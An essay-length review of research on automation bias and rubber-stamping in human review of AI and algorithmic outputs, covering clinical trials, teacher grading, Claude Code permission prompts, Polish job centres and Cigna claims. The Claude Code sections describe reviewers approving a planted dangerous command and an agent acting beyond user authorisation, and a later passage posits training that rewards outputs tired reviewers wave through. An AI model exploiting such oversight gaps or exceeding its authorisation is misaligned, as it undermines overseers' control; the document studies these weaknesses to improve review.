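Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual reference works. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

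Three other physicians, who did not know which group a participant belonged to, scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. The average score was 84.9% in the group with sound recommendations and 73.3% in the group with the faulty set. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The physician's preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

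These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations in the faulty set were sound. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. Using the chatbot was optional. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that wrong information from any source would have had this effect. A physician who reads an incorrect laboratory result or a colleague's mistaken note will also diagnose less accurately, and nobody would call that automation bias. The trial cannot test this objection, because every recommendation came from ChatGPT and the physicians knew it.

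The comparison group received correct recommendations, so it may have scored higher than unaided physicians would have. Part of the 14-point difference could therefore come from the benefit of correct advice rather than harm from the errors.

A design that separates these explanations would give the same cases and the same advice to five groups:

| Advice | Source given to the physician |
|---|---|
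| None | – |
| Correct | AI system |
| Correct | Experienced colleague |
| Wrong | AI system |
| Wrong | Experienced colleague |

Comparing wrong advice with no advice would show how much harm the errors do. Comparing the two groups with wrong advice would show how much of that harm depends on the advice coming from a machine. The groups with correct advice would show whether physicians listen more to one source regardless of whether its advice is right, which would be a good habit if that source were usually right.

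### The same wrong mark from a colleague or a machine

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, June 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to this design. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and asked what mark the exercise deserved. The suggested mark was always wrong. They randomised whether teachers were told it came from a colleague or an AI grader, and whether it was too harsh or too lenient.

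The exercise had five parts, and the teachers could see which ones the student got right. The fair mark was 8 for four right answers and 2 for one. The researchers measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair mark and called this difference the grading fairness gap.

| Suggested mark of 5 | Fair mark | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI mark | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
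|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, the gap was about 22% larger after adjustment if teachers believed that the mark came from an AI system, and about 14% larger in the unadjusted averages. For lenient marks, the label made no significant difference. The interval for lenient marks is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, but a separate test found that the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient marks.

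In the harsh version, the gap was about 1.4 points when the suggested mark was attributed to a colleague, and the AI label added 0.3. Zwaan and colleagues therefore seem to be right about the larger part of the effect, though the study had no group without a suggested mark, so some of the 1.4 points may be ordinary disagreement about how to grade. Their objection does not explain the added 0.3 points, because the work and the suggested mark were the same under both labels.

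The researchers think teachers left the AI system's harsh marks alone because they saw it as competent and responsible, but the evidence for this is weak. Teachers answered the questions about competence only after choosing a mark, so they may have been justifying their choice. The researchers also report that teachers rated the AI grader's ability below the human's in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that teachers deferred to the AI system because they had a higher opinion of it.

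The task was also unusually easy, because a teacher only had to count the right answers. It therefore tested whether teachers were willing to correct a mistake more than whether they could find one. Where the right mark is harder to work out, people may rely more on the AI system or trust their own judgement more.

An earlier experiment on physicians found that labelling advice as AI-generated did no extra harm. In *Do as AI Say*, Susanne Gaube, Harini Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 265 physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Human experts had written all of the advice, but the researchers attributed some of it to an AI system. Wrong advice made the physicians' diagnoses worse whichever source they believed it came from. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when it carried the AI label. Because physicians failed to filter out inaccurate advice, *Investigating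 physician trust in AI systems* concludes that designers can change how an AI system presents its advice, although nobody can regulate what physicians tell one another.

Together, these two experiments suggest that most of what people call automation bias is a general tendency to follow wrong advice, which is sometimes slightly stronger when the advice comes from a machine. That makes the problem no smaller for a hospital, because an AI system gives advice on every case, while colleagues give it only occasionally.

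### An AI system that slowly fails

The studies so far added errors to advice whose overall reliability stayed constant. In practice, a system can also become less reliable over time, for instance because a hospital buys new equipment that produces different images. The reviewer then has to notice that their earlier trust in the system is no longer justified.

Schlicker and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in November 2026. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The participants had read that the system was 96% accurate, but the researchers had written its recommendations themselves. They made 90% of the recommendations correct for the first ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, and none for the last ten.

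Half the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The others first had to listen, classify the sound and say how confident they were. They then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers expected the second arrangement to protect people's own judgement.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half of the sounds in each block were abnormal, so guessing would have given 50%. The physicians did not follow the system blindly, since always accepting its advice would have given 0% in the last block. But among those who answered before seeing the advice, first answers were equally accurate in every block. They could classify the sounds, but changed right answers to wrong ones after seeing the recommendation.

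Afterwards, only 12.5% of participants mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed the decline. Someone who is right 80% of the time should disagree with a 96% accurate system on about two recordings in ten, and with a system that is always wrong on about eight in ten. This is a large change, but participants were never told who had been right. Many apparently blamed themselves. Among those who judged first, confidence in their own initial answers fell sooner than trust in the system.

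Judging before seeing the advice did not help. In the last block, people who did so classified 52% correctly, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice straight away. The researchers had predicted the opposite, but this result is not enough to conclude that judging first does harm. With 24 people in each group, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 27 points.

Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports the more intuitive result that both laypeople and physicians deferred more when they saw an AI recommendation before forming a view. Explanations written by a language model had a particularly strong effect on physicians when they came first. The order may have mattered differently in the heart-sounds trial because its system gave only a one-word verdict, with no explanation to shape how participants listened.

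The trial has other limits. More than a third of the participants were final-year medical students, although experience made no difference to the results. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong. The mismatched pictures make it more striking that so few participants noticed, but they may also have caused part of the fall in accuracy.

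People do notice AI errors in some other tasks. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports a classification experiment in which 81.6% of participants said afterwards that they had detected the AI's errors, as did 93% of those warned beforehand. Participants who accepted the wrong advice most freely also tended to find the system more helpful. Errors may be harder to notice when the case itself is difficult to judge. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) found in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* that physicians, like other people, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI system's suggestions.

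### Experts who overrule the machine

The best-known counter-example comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate with the help of a score that estimates the risk to the child. For a time, a technical fault made the software display wrong scores for some children. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the records to recalculate what the scores should have been, and compared these with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made.

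Staff decisions changed after the county introduced the tool, so staff took some account of it. But they were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule the recommendation.

Unlike the participants in many experiments, the staff could judge the risk without relying on the score, because they had heard or read the caller's allegations and could look up the family's history. They could therefore notice if a family with a long record of serious reports received a low score. The study shows that experienced people doing their real work can treat good and bad advice differently. It does not show that they caught every wrong score, or that each of their decisions was right for the child, since even a correctly calculated score is only an estimate.

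Other studies have found that some experts give AI advice too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI system whose predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists. Access to the predictions did not improve the radiologists' average performance. They adjusted their assessments towards the AI system's predictions, but not enough, and treated those predictions as independent of their own. If a radiologist and an AI system both take the same shadow for a tumour, the second opinion adds little because it comes from the same image, and a radiologist who counts it as new evidence becomes too sure. The predictions improved performance when the AI system was very confident and worsened it when the system was uncertain.

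In *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 Danish family doctors written cases of possible urinary infection, followed by a test result. Some doctors read that the result came from an AI tool, and others that it came from a dipstick, the cheap urine test they use every day. The stated accuracy was the same for both. Doctors changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI tool, and about a third of them practically ignored it.

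The doctors also misread what the AI result meant. The test detected 80% of infections and correctly cleared 60% of patients without one. A positive result doubles the odds of an infection, and a negative one divides them by three. If a patient had a 50% chance of infection before the test, the chance rises to 67% after a positive result and falls to 25% after a negative one. Doctors allowed for the negative result being more informative when they used the dipstick, but treated the AI tool's positive and negative results as equally informative, so they prescribed more antibiotics after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

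This is strong evidence against a general tendency to believe machines, but it doesn't contradict Goulas and colleagues. The teachers compared an AI system with a colleague, whereas the doctors compared an unfamiliar tool with a test they had used for years. The doctors may have distrusted the tool because it was new to them, and might have been just as wary of a new chemical test.

The findings from experiments with planted errors and from experiments that measure how much weight people give to advice can also both be true of the same person. A radiologist who gives AI advice only half the weight it deserves will still shift toward the wrong answer when the advice is wrong. A researcher who looks only at planted errors will see that shift and conclude that the radiologist relies too much on the AI system. But over all cases, including the many in which the advice was right, the same radiologist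 relies on it too little.

### Learning or giving in?

Laboratory studies last an hour or two, so they cannot show what happens when a reviewer works with the same tool for years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists at a large American hospital system that had introduced an AI tool for finding blood clots in the lungs. Its data cover 117,063 scans.

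In the first year, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the tool reported. In the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then levelled off. When the tool found no clot, they disagreed in only 2% to 3% of cases throughout. The researchers say the fall in rejections could mean that radiologists had learned when the tool was right, or that they had begun to defer to it.

The right rejection rate depends on what share of the tool's reports are false. Pooled results suggest that AI systems of this kind detect 88% of clots and correctly clear 86% of scans without one. If 15% of scans show a clot, only about 53% of such a system's reports are true, and a radiologist who rejects 12% accepts many false ones. If the system instead correctly clears 98% of clot-free scans, about 89% of its reports are true, and a 12% rejection rate is about right. The same rate can therefore reflect good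 judgement or too much deference, and independent experts would have to re-read a sample of the scans to tell which.

Patients' death rates stayed roughly the same, which is reassuring, but they would change noticeably only if the quality of diagnosis changed a lot. The differences between radiologists are more worrying. Even after five years, some rejected half of the clots the tool reported, while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless their patients differed a great deal, some radiologists must have been trusting the tool too much or too little.

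Frequent disagreement does not necessarily mean careful review either. The researchers roughly measured each radiologist's attention by recording how often they moved the mouse over the tool's alerts. Radiologists who did this for 8% of alerts agreed with 81% of the reported clots, as did those who did it for 45%. The group in between agreed with 91%. Apparently, some radiologists disagreed because they looked closely at the alerts, and others because they paid them little attention.

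### What makes the difference

The task matters because it determines what other evidence the reviewer has. The hotline staff had case files and callers' accounts, while participants in the heart-sounds trial had a few seconds of recording and a claim that the system was 96% accurate. But independent evidence is not enough if people don't act on it. The Greek teachers could count the right answers, and the students in the flight simulator had gauges they knew were correct.

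Expertise reduces automation bias, but less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly after a right suggestion | Rated correctly after a wrong suggestion |
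|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the others, but still got more than half of those cases wrong. All of the suggestions were labelled as AI, so the experiment can't show how the radiologists would have treated a colleague's mistakes.

Experience may also make people less likely to accept good advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, an AI system correctly identified every severe case of a narrowed heart valve, while cardiologists working alone misdiagnosed 20.6% of them. Their reports changed little when they had the system's help, and the most experienced cardiologists changed theirs least. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) found in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* that medical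 students gained most from AI where they were weakest, but did not seem able to tell when it was helping or misleading them. Experience seems to reduce the influence of AI advice in general more than it improves people's ability to tell good advice from bad.

There is little sign that knowing about AI protects reviewers from automation bias. The physicians in Pakistan showed the bias even though they had taken a course in evaluating AI answers. The Greek teachers' extra deference to harsh AI marks was clearest among those who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, although some of these group differences could be due to chance. Help at the moment of decision may do more than a course. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, an accuracy rating beside each recommendation, together with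 a note on the chatbot's general accuracy, raised physicians' scores by 7.6 points.

Accountability can reduce automation bias or increase it, depending on what people have to answer for. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), a follow-up to the flight experiment, found that students made fewer errors of both kinds when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But professionals often have to answer for other things, such as disagreeing with an AI system. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who do so could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

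Doctors are under pressure to agree with the system, because rejecting correct advice leaves a record that they were warned, while accepting wrong advice lets them cite the system in their defence. Reviewers don't always give in to such pressure, as the hotline staff overruled wrong scores even though they had to go to a supervisor to do it. Still, a hospital that asks radiologists for a written reason only when they reject an alert makes it easier to agree, even if it wants them to judge for themselves.

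## Rubber-stamping: approval without examination

Rubber-stamping is approval without any examination that could have led to a rejection. Some reviewers click "approve" on requests they haven't read. Opening a file for two seconds when a real check would take five minutes is also rubber-stamping. By contrast, a radiologist who adopts a wrong AI suggestion has usually looked at the scan but given the suggestion too much weight.

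Automation bias and rubber-stamping need different remedies, even though both can appear in a log as a wrong output that a person accepted. Better information about an AI system's accuracy may help a biased reviewer weigh its advice, but it doesn't help someone who approves fifty cases with one click. People can also rubber-stamp the results of a system they distrust, as staff in Polish job centres seem to have done.

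### Why a high approval rate proves little

Suppose an AI agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are faulty. One reviewer reads them all and rejects those 30. Another reads none of them and rejects 30 at random to look diligent. Both approve 97% of the requests, but the second reviewer stops, on average, only about one of the faulty ones.

If one request in 10,000 is faulty, a perfect reviewer may approve everything for weeks, so a 100% approval rate does not by itself show rubber-stamping. To find out whether a reviewer is examining requests, an organisation needs evidence other than the approval record.

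### Time, overrides and planted faults

The easiest evidence of rubber-stamping to collect is the time spent on each case, compared with the time a check takes. A doctor who reads 240 words a minute needs 75 seconds to read a 300-word summary. If the doctor approved it after ten seconds, they can't have read it all. A long time proves much less, because the doctor may have left the summary open during lunch.

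In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also list trends that can be warning signs. Reviewers may take less and less time while approving as much as before, or take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. They may disagree with the agent less often as a shift goes on, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Each sign has an innocent explanation, since experienced reviewers get faster and agents improve. The researchers also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may change their behaviour to satisfy the measure. For example, a reviewer who knows that the software flags approvals made in under a minute can wait a minute before approving.

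A second test compares overrides with a known error rate. If independent experts find that 5% of outputs are faulty and the reviewer stops only 1% of outputs, the reviewer has caught at most a fifth of the faults, even if every stop was justified:

highest possible catch rate = share of outputs stopped ÷ share of outputs that are faulty

This test can expose poor review but can't establish good review. A reviewer who stops 5% of outputs may have stopped the wrong ones.

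Planting errors directly measures what share of them a reviewer catches, but the organisation has to intercept any missed ones before they do harm. Airports, for example, use X-ray software that inserts images of weapons into pictures of real bags. Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors "canaries" and suggest that missing one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

The number of planted faults an organisation needs depends on the miss rate it wants to rule out. If a reviewer misses a share p of all faults, the chance of catching n faults in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the reviewer catches all n, the highest miss rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the p that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

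| Planted faults, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate (exact) | By the rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

An organisation that wants to claim its reviewer misses no more than 1% of faults therefore needs the reviewer to catch about 300 planted faults without a miss. If the reviewer checks 100 cases a day and one of them contains a planted fault, the test takes 300 working days. Even a reviewer who misses only one fault in 200 has a 22% chance of catching all 300.

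Detecting rubber-stamping takes far less effort. By the same arithmetic, a reviewer who catches none of ten planted faults has a true catch rate of at most about 26%. A hospital can find out within a couple of weeks that nobody is checking, but may need more than a year to show that someone is checking very well.

These figures hold only if the planted faults resemble the real ones. A wildly wrong dose is easy to plant and catch, but a reviewer who catches 300 of them may still miss every subtle omission. The planted faults should also be rare, because reviewers who see one in every ten cases learn to expect them.

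### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default for the user's approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. At that time, users accepted 93% of the prompts. By August, they accepted 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

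Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent showed them for approval, a much higher rate than for the command prompts. This suggests that the same product can get both careful and careless answers from its users, but it doesn't prove that they were careless with the prompts. Most commands are routine, while a plan proposes what to do next, and the user may want something else.

The better evidence comes from a controlled study in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

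The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated classifier, a program that decides which of the agent's actions to block, and it stopped 937, or 89%. The published figures allow a full comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
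| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the human reviewers and the classifier both had to approve each command, together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, six more than the classifier's 937.

Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% of the time for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so this compares different people at different points in their sessions. Anthropic does not explain how the vendor chose when to show the command. If the vendor chose at random, repetition is the likely cause of the drop. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt, part of the drop is due to the larger share of fast clickers among the later testers.

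The 13.6% is also hard to interpret because each tester faced only one planted fault. Every tester might catch about one dangerous command in seven, or 14% of testers might read every prompt while the rest read none. A company deciding whom to put in charge of approvals would want to know which, and would have to plant several faults per person to find out.

People might be more careful in their own projects than the testers were. The testers had no files of their own to lose, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer whose company's database is at stake, but people who know they are being evaluated usually try harder. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those under the classifier. This comparison also favors the classifier,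 but users had chosen which mode to work in, an AI model graded the harm, and only flagged sessions counted.

Anthropic published these figures to justify a product change. From 14 August, new sessions on several of its plans would use the classifier by default in place of the prompts, which lets the agent work longer without interruption. The company therefore had an interest in manual approval performing poorly, and it chose to compare the classifier with the typical user. In an earlier, more reserved article, Anthropic reported that the classifier had missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised. It wrote that the switch was "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

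Even so, 13.6% is not a plausible result of careful reading, because the commands were clearly dangerous and the testers were professionals. Most of them probably did not read the prompt, or read it without considering that the answer might be no.

### Polish job centres

In 2014 Poland introduced a scoring system in its public job centres, which operate in almost 350 towns and cities. The software assigned each unemployed person to one of three profiles using 24 pieces of information, such as age, disability and answers to a computer-based interview. The profile determined what help the person could apply for. About 30% of the unemployed ended up in the third profile, for which job centres had little to offer.

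Staff could accept or refuse the result. In early statistics, they refused just under 1 in 100, according to Jędrzej Niklas's AlgorithmWatch article *Poland*. Most lacked time to consider decisions in detail. They also feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision.

Staff rarely overruled the software, but automation bias would be a poor description of their behaviour because many of them had a low opinion of it. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted changes to the system. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to study why staff who were critical of the algorithm were still reluctant to overrule it. It points to policy and the way offices were organised.

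The researchers also found that staff worked around the software without openly correcting it. Their earlier article, *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018), explains that counsellors conducted the interviews, decided how to put each question, and fitted the answers into fixed lists. The question about the main obstacle to finding work, for instance, had 22 possible answers. A counsellor who thought that someone belonged in the second profile could record the answers accordingly and then accept the result, and the log would show only an acceptance even though the counsellor had made a judgement.

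The override rate therefore understates how much influence staff had. It also can't be used to work out how many profiles they should have changed. No law set out who belonged in which profile, so there was no agreed standard for identifying the wrong ones. Many offices treated the computer's result as final, while others used it as one part of a wider assessment.

The labour ministry meant the profile as advice and wanted staff to have the last word, but it also wanted decisions to be more uniform across the country. Staff who changed many profiles would have used their discretion as intended but made decisions less uniform. By January 2018 the government had admitted problems and said it planned to change the system, according to HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018). Later that year the Constitutional Court found a breach of the constitution, mainly because parliament should have decided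 what data the tool could use. The government then decided to abolish the scoring by December 2019.

### Cigna's claim reviews

Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that internal records from the insurer Cigna indicated its doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

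Cigna used software called PxDx to compare the procedure on each claim with the patient's diagnosis and flag claims where the pairing did not match the company's list. According to former employees, company doctors then signed off on the software's results in batches, rejecting the claims without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

One of these patients, himself a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not medically necessary. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on the grounds that the patient had no previously documented deficiency. An outside reviewer then read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

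Cigna rejected this account of its process. In a statement of July 2023, Cigna (2023) complained of "media misrepresentations" and described PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster. Its longer reply makes several points:

- PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and Cigna automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through it.
- The review takes place after treatment, so nobody goes without care, and the physician can resubmit the claim with a different diagnosis code or appeal.
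- The software matches codes and uses no artificial intelligence.
- Medical directors have no incentive to reject claims, and the savings go to Cigna's clients.

Cigna also maintains that its medical directors review the claims whose codes do not match. A doctor can confirm in 1.2 seconds that two codes differ, but the software has already done that, so the doctor adds nothing. Deciding whether a test was necessary for a particular patient requires the patient's record, which nobody can open and read in that time. If the former employees are right that doctors never saw the records, the signature was a rubber stamp whichever check was intended, even though the software was a simple matching program.

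The speed is not a measure of how many rejections were wrong. According to a later ProPublica report, a congressional committee chair pointed out that about 80% of the refusals Cigna's Medicare Advantage members appealed were overturned. But those refusals came from a different process, in which patients ask for approval before treatment. Members appealed only about one in five refusals, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

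Lawsuits over PxDx remain unresolved. In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of one case to proceed but dismissed the claims for denied benefits, with permission to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). A filing in *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp* (2026) shows that the parties were still gathering evidence in August 2026, while a second class action was also under way.

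### From careful review to routine approval

The simplest cause of rubber-stamping is volume. One Cigna medical director rejected 121,000 claims in two months. That takes about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds per claim, but at five minutes per claim it would take about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work. An organisation that gives one person that many cases has already decided that the person will not examine them, whatever the job description requires.

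Repetition can have the same effect even when the volume is manageable. A programmer who has approved 60 harmless commands has learned that reading the prompt takes a few seconds and almost never makes a difference. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) quotes Eric Brandwine, a security executive at Amazon, who says that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compares this to hospital alarms, which new staff run to and experienced staff ignore after enough false ones. The article also notes that Amazon sells AI agents and would profit if customers dropped the human checkpoint. Brandwine was speaking from experience and gave no measurements, but the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers fits his description.

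Tired reviewers may also get rid of the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands in advance. Nearly all of these users had made the rule broad enough to cover practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. An organisation that counts only answered prompts would miss all the actions that never triggered a prompt.

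People also miss more faults when faults are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 by asking volunteers to search cluttered images, somewhat like X-rays of luggage, for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. Later experiments suggested that when tools were rare, volunteers saw about as well but were readier to answer "nothing there", a criterion shift in signal detection terms.

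Radiologists missed a larger share of cancers when cancers were rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added known cancer cases to a hospital's regular breast-screening queue, where few cases are cancers, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cases. In a laboratory session where half of the cases were cancers, radiologists missed 12% of those same cases. A test with many planted faults can therefore make reviewers look much better than they are in ordinary work.

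The low-prevalence effect makes rubber-stamping more likely, because people who expect to find nothing stop searching sooner. It is not itself rubber-stamping, since radiologists who miss a rare cancer are still looking at the images. As an AI system improves, its faults become rarer and reviewers have less reason to keep looking. In Lijo's model of reviewing time, stopping altogether is the right choice once faults are rare enough. Stopping becomes a problem when the organisation still tells patients or customers that a person has checked every case.

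Reviewers can ration their attention without approving everything. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examined verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to extreme risk scores and disregarded those in the middle of the range. They were discussing the families anyway, so they still considered families whose scores they disregarded.

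### Who pays for a careful check

Careful review takes time and may annoy a supervisor, while someone else usually bears the harm of a missed fault. The Polish clerks could get into trouble for changing an unemployed person's profile, but if they left a wrong profile in place, it was the unemployed person who lost access to training. A clerk in that position is safer signing, even after noticing a problem.

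Real review can cost an organisation more than it saves, as Cigna's case suggests. In 2014 the company considered adding a test of the nervous system to the PxDx list. It expected to reject about 17,800 more claims a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary medical rejection, reviewed by a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. At that cost, the plan made financial sense only if the doctor spent almost no time on each claim, whether the savings went to Cigna or, as the company insists, to its clients.

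Medical directors also received a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled. Cigna denies that they had any reason to favour rejection, and a case count doesn't directly reward rejection. But it shows how fast directors work without showing how carefully they review. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing such targets and not assigning review to people who benefit when an output is approved. Users of a coding agent do benefit, since each approval brings their own task closer to completion.

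### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers may also become less able to examine a case. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants. Designers automate the routine work and leave people to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But operators keep their skill by doing the routine work, and they know the state of the plant because they have been running it. After some years of monitoring, they have less practice and know less about the state of the plant, and the cases that reach them are the hardest.

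Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They distinguish the gradual loss of skill from a quicker loss of awareness. Programmers who watch an agent write code, instead of writing it themselves, have to work out why each part is there before they can find even a simple mistake. New staff may never acquire the skill.

The evidence in their position paper is uneven. It draws on studies of how using AI for tasks such as writing essays affects people, on programmers' accounts of their own boredom, and on decades of research into older kinds of automation. Few of these studies followed reviewers over time and measured the share of errors they caught. The claim that reviewing itself wears down the ability to review is therefore plausible but mostly an inference.

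More direct evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using an AI tool that points out growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the tool, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the tool was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign the tool at random, and the patients or workload may have changed in the meantime. If the tool did cause the drop, it weakened a skill the doctors had practised for years in only a few months.

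Losing skill also gives a reviewer less reason to check at all. In the earlier example based on Lijo's model, a reviewer who needed five minutes on average to find a fault had reason to check a system that gets 1% of its drafts wrong, because checking was worthwhile above an error rate of about 0.85%. If a reviewer who is out of practice needs 10 minutes, that threshold rises to about 1.7%. Checking the same system is then no longer worth the reviewer's time, so the reviewer stops checking and loses more practice.

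Mitchell and colleagues worry that the AI system may also change, because training on human approval favours whatever reviewers let through. If tired reviewers approve anything that reads smoothly, training would favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would give the next reviewer less reason to read closely. The researchers propose this loop as a possibility and have not measured it. A developer could look for it by planting faults and excluding from the training data the approvals of reviewers who miss them.

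## Whether aids and second opinions make review more reliable

A reviewer who defers to an AI system or has stopped reading its output may do better with help. An organisation can add a second reviewer, delay showing the system's answer, or supply a program that comments on the answer. The benefit depends on how accurate the help is and whether it makes mistakes on different cases from the reviewer.

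### Two checks on the same output

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of faults. If their errors are independent, the second reviewer also misses 20% of the faults that got past the first, so 4% get past both. If they tend to miss the same faults, more get through. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

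The probability that two reviewers both miss a fault is p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are their miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both reviewers miss exactly the same faults. If each reviewer misses 20% of faults and their errors are independent, 4% of faults get through. A correlation of 0.5 raises this to 12%, so the second reviewer catches only 40% of what the first missed, instead of 80%.

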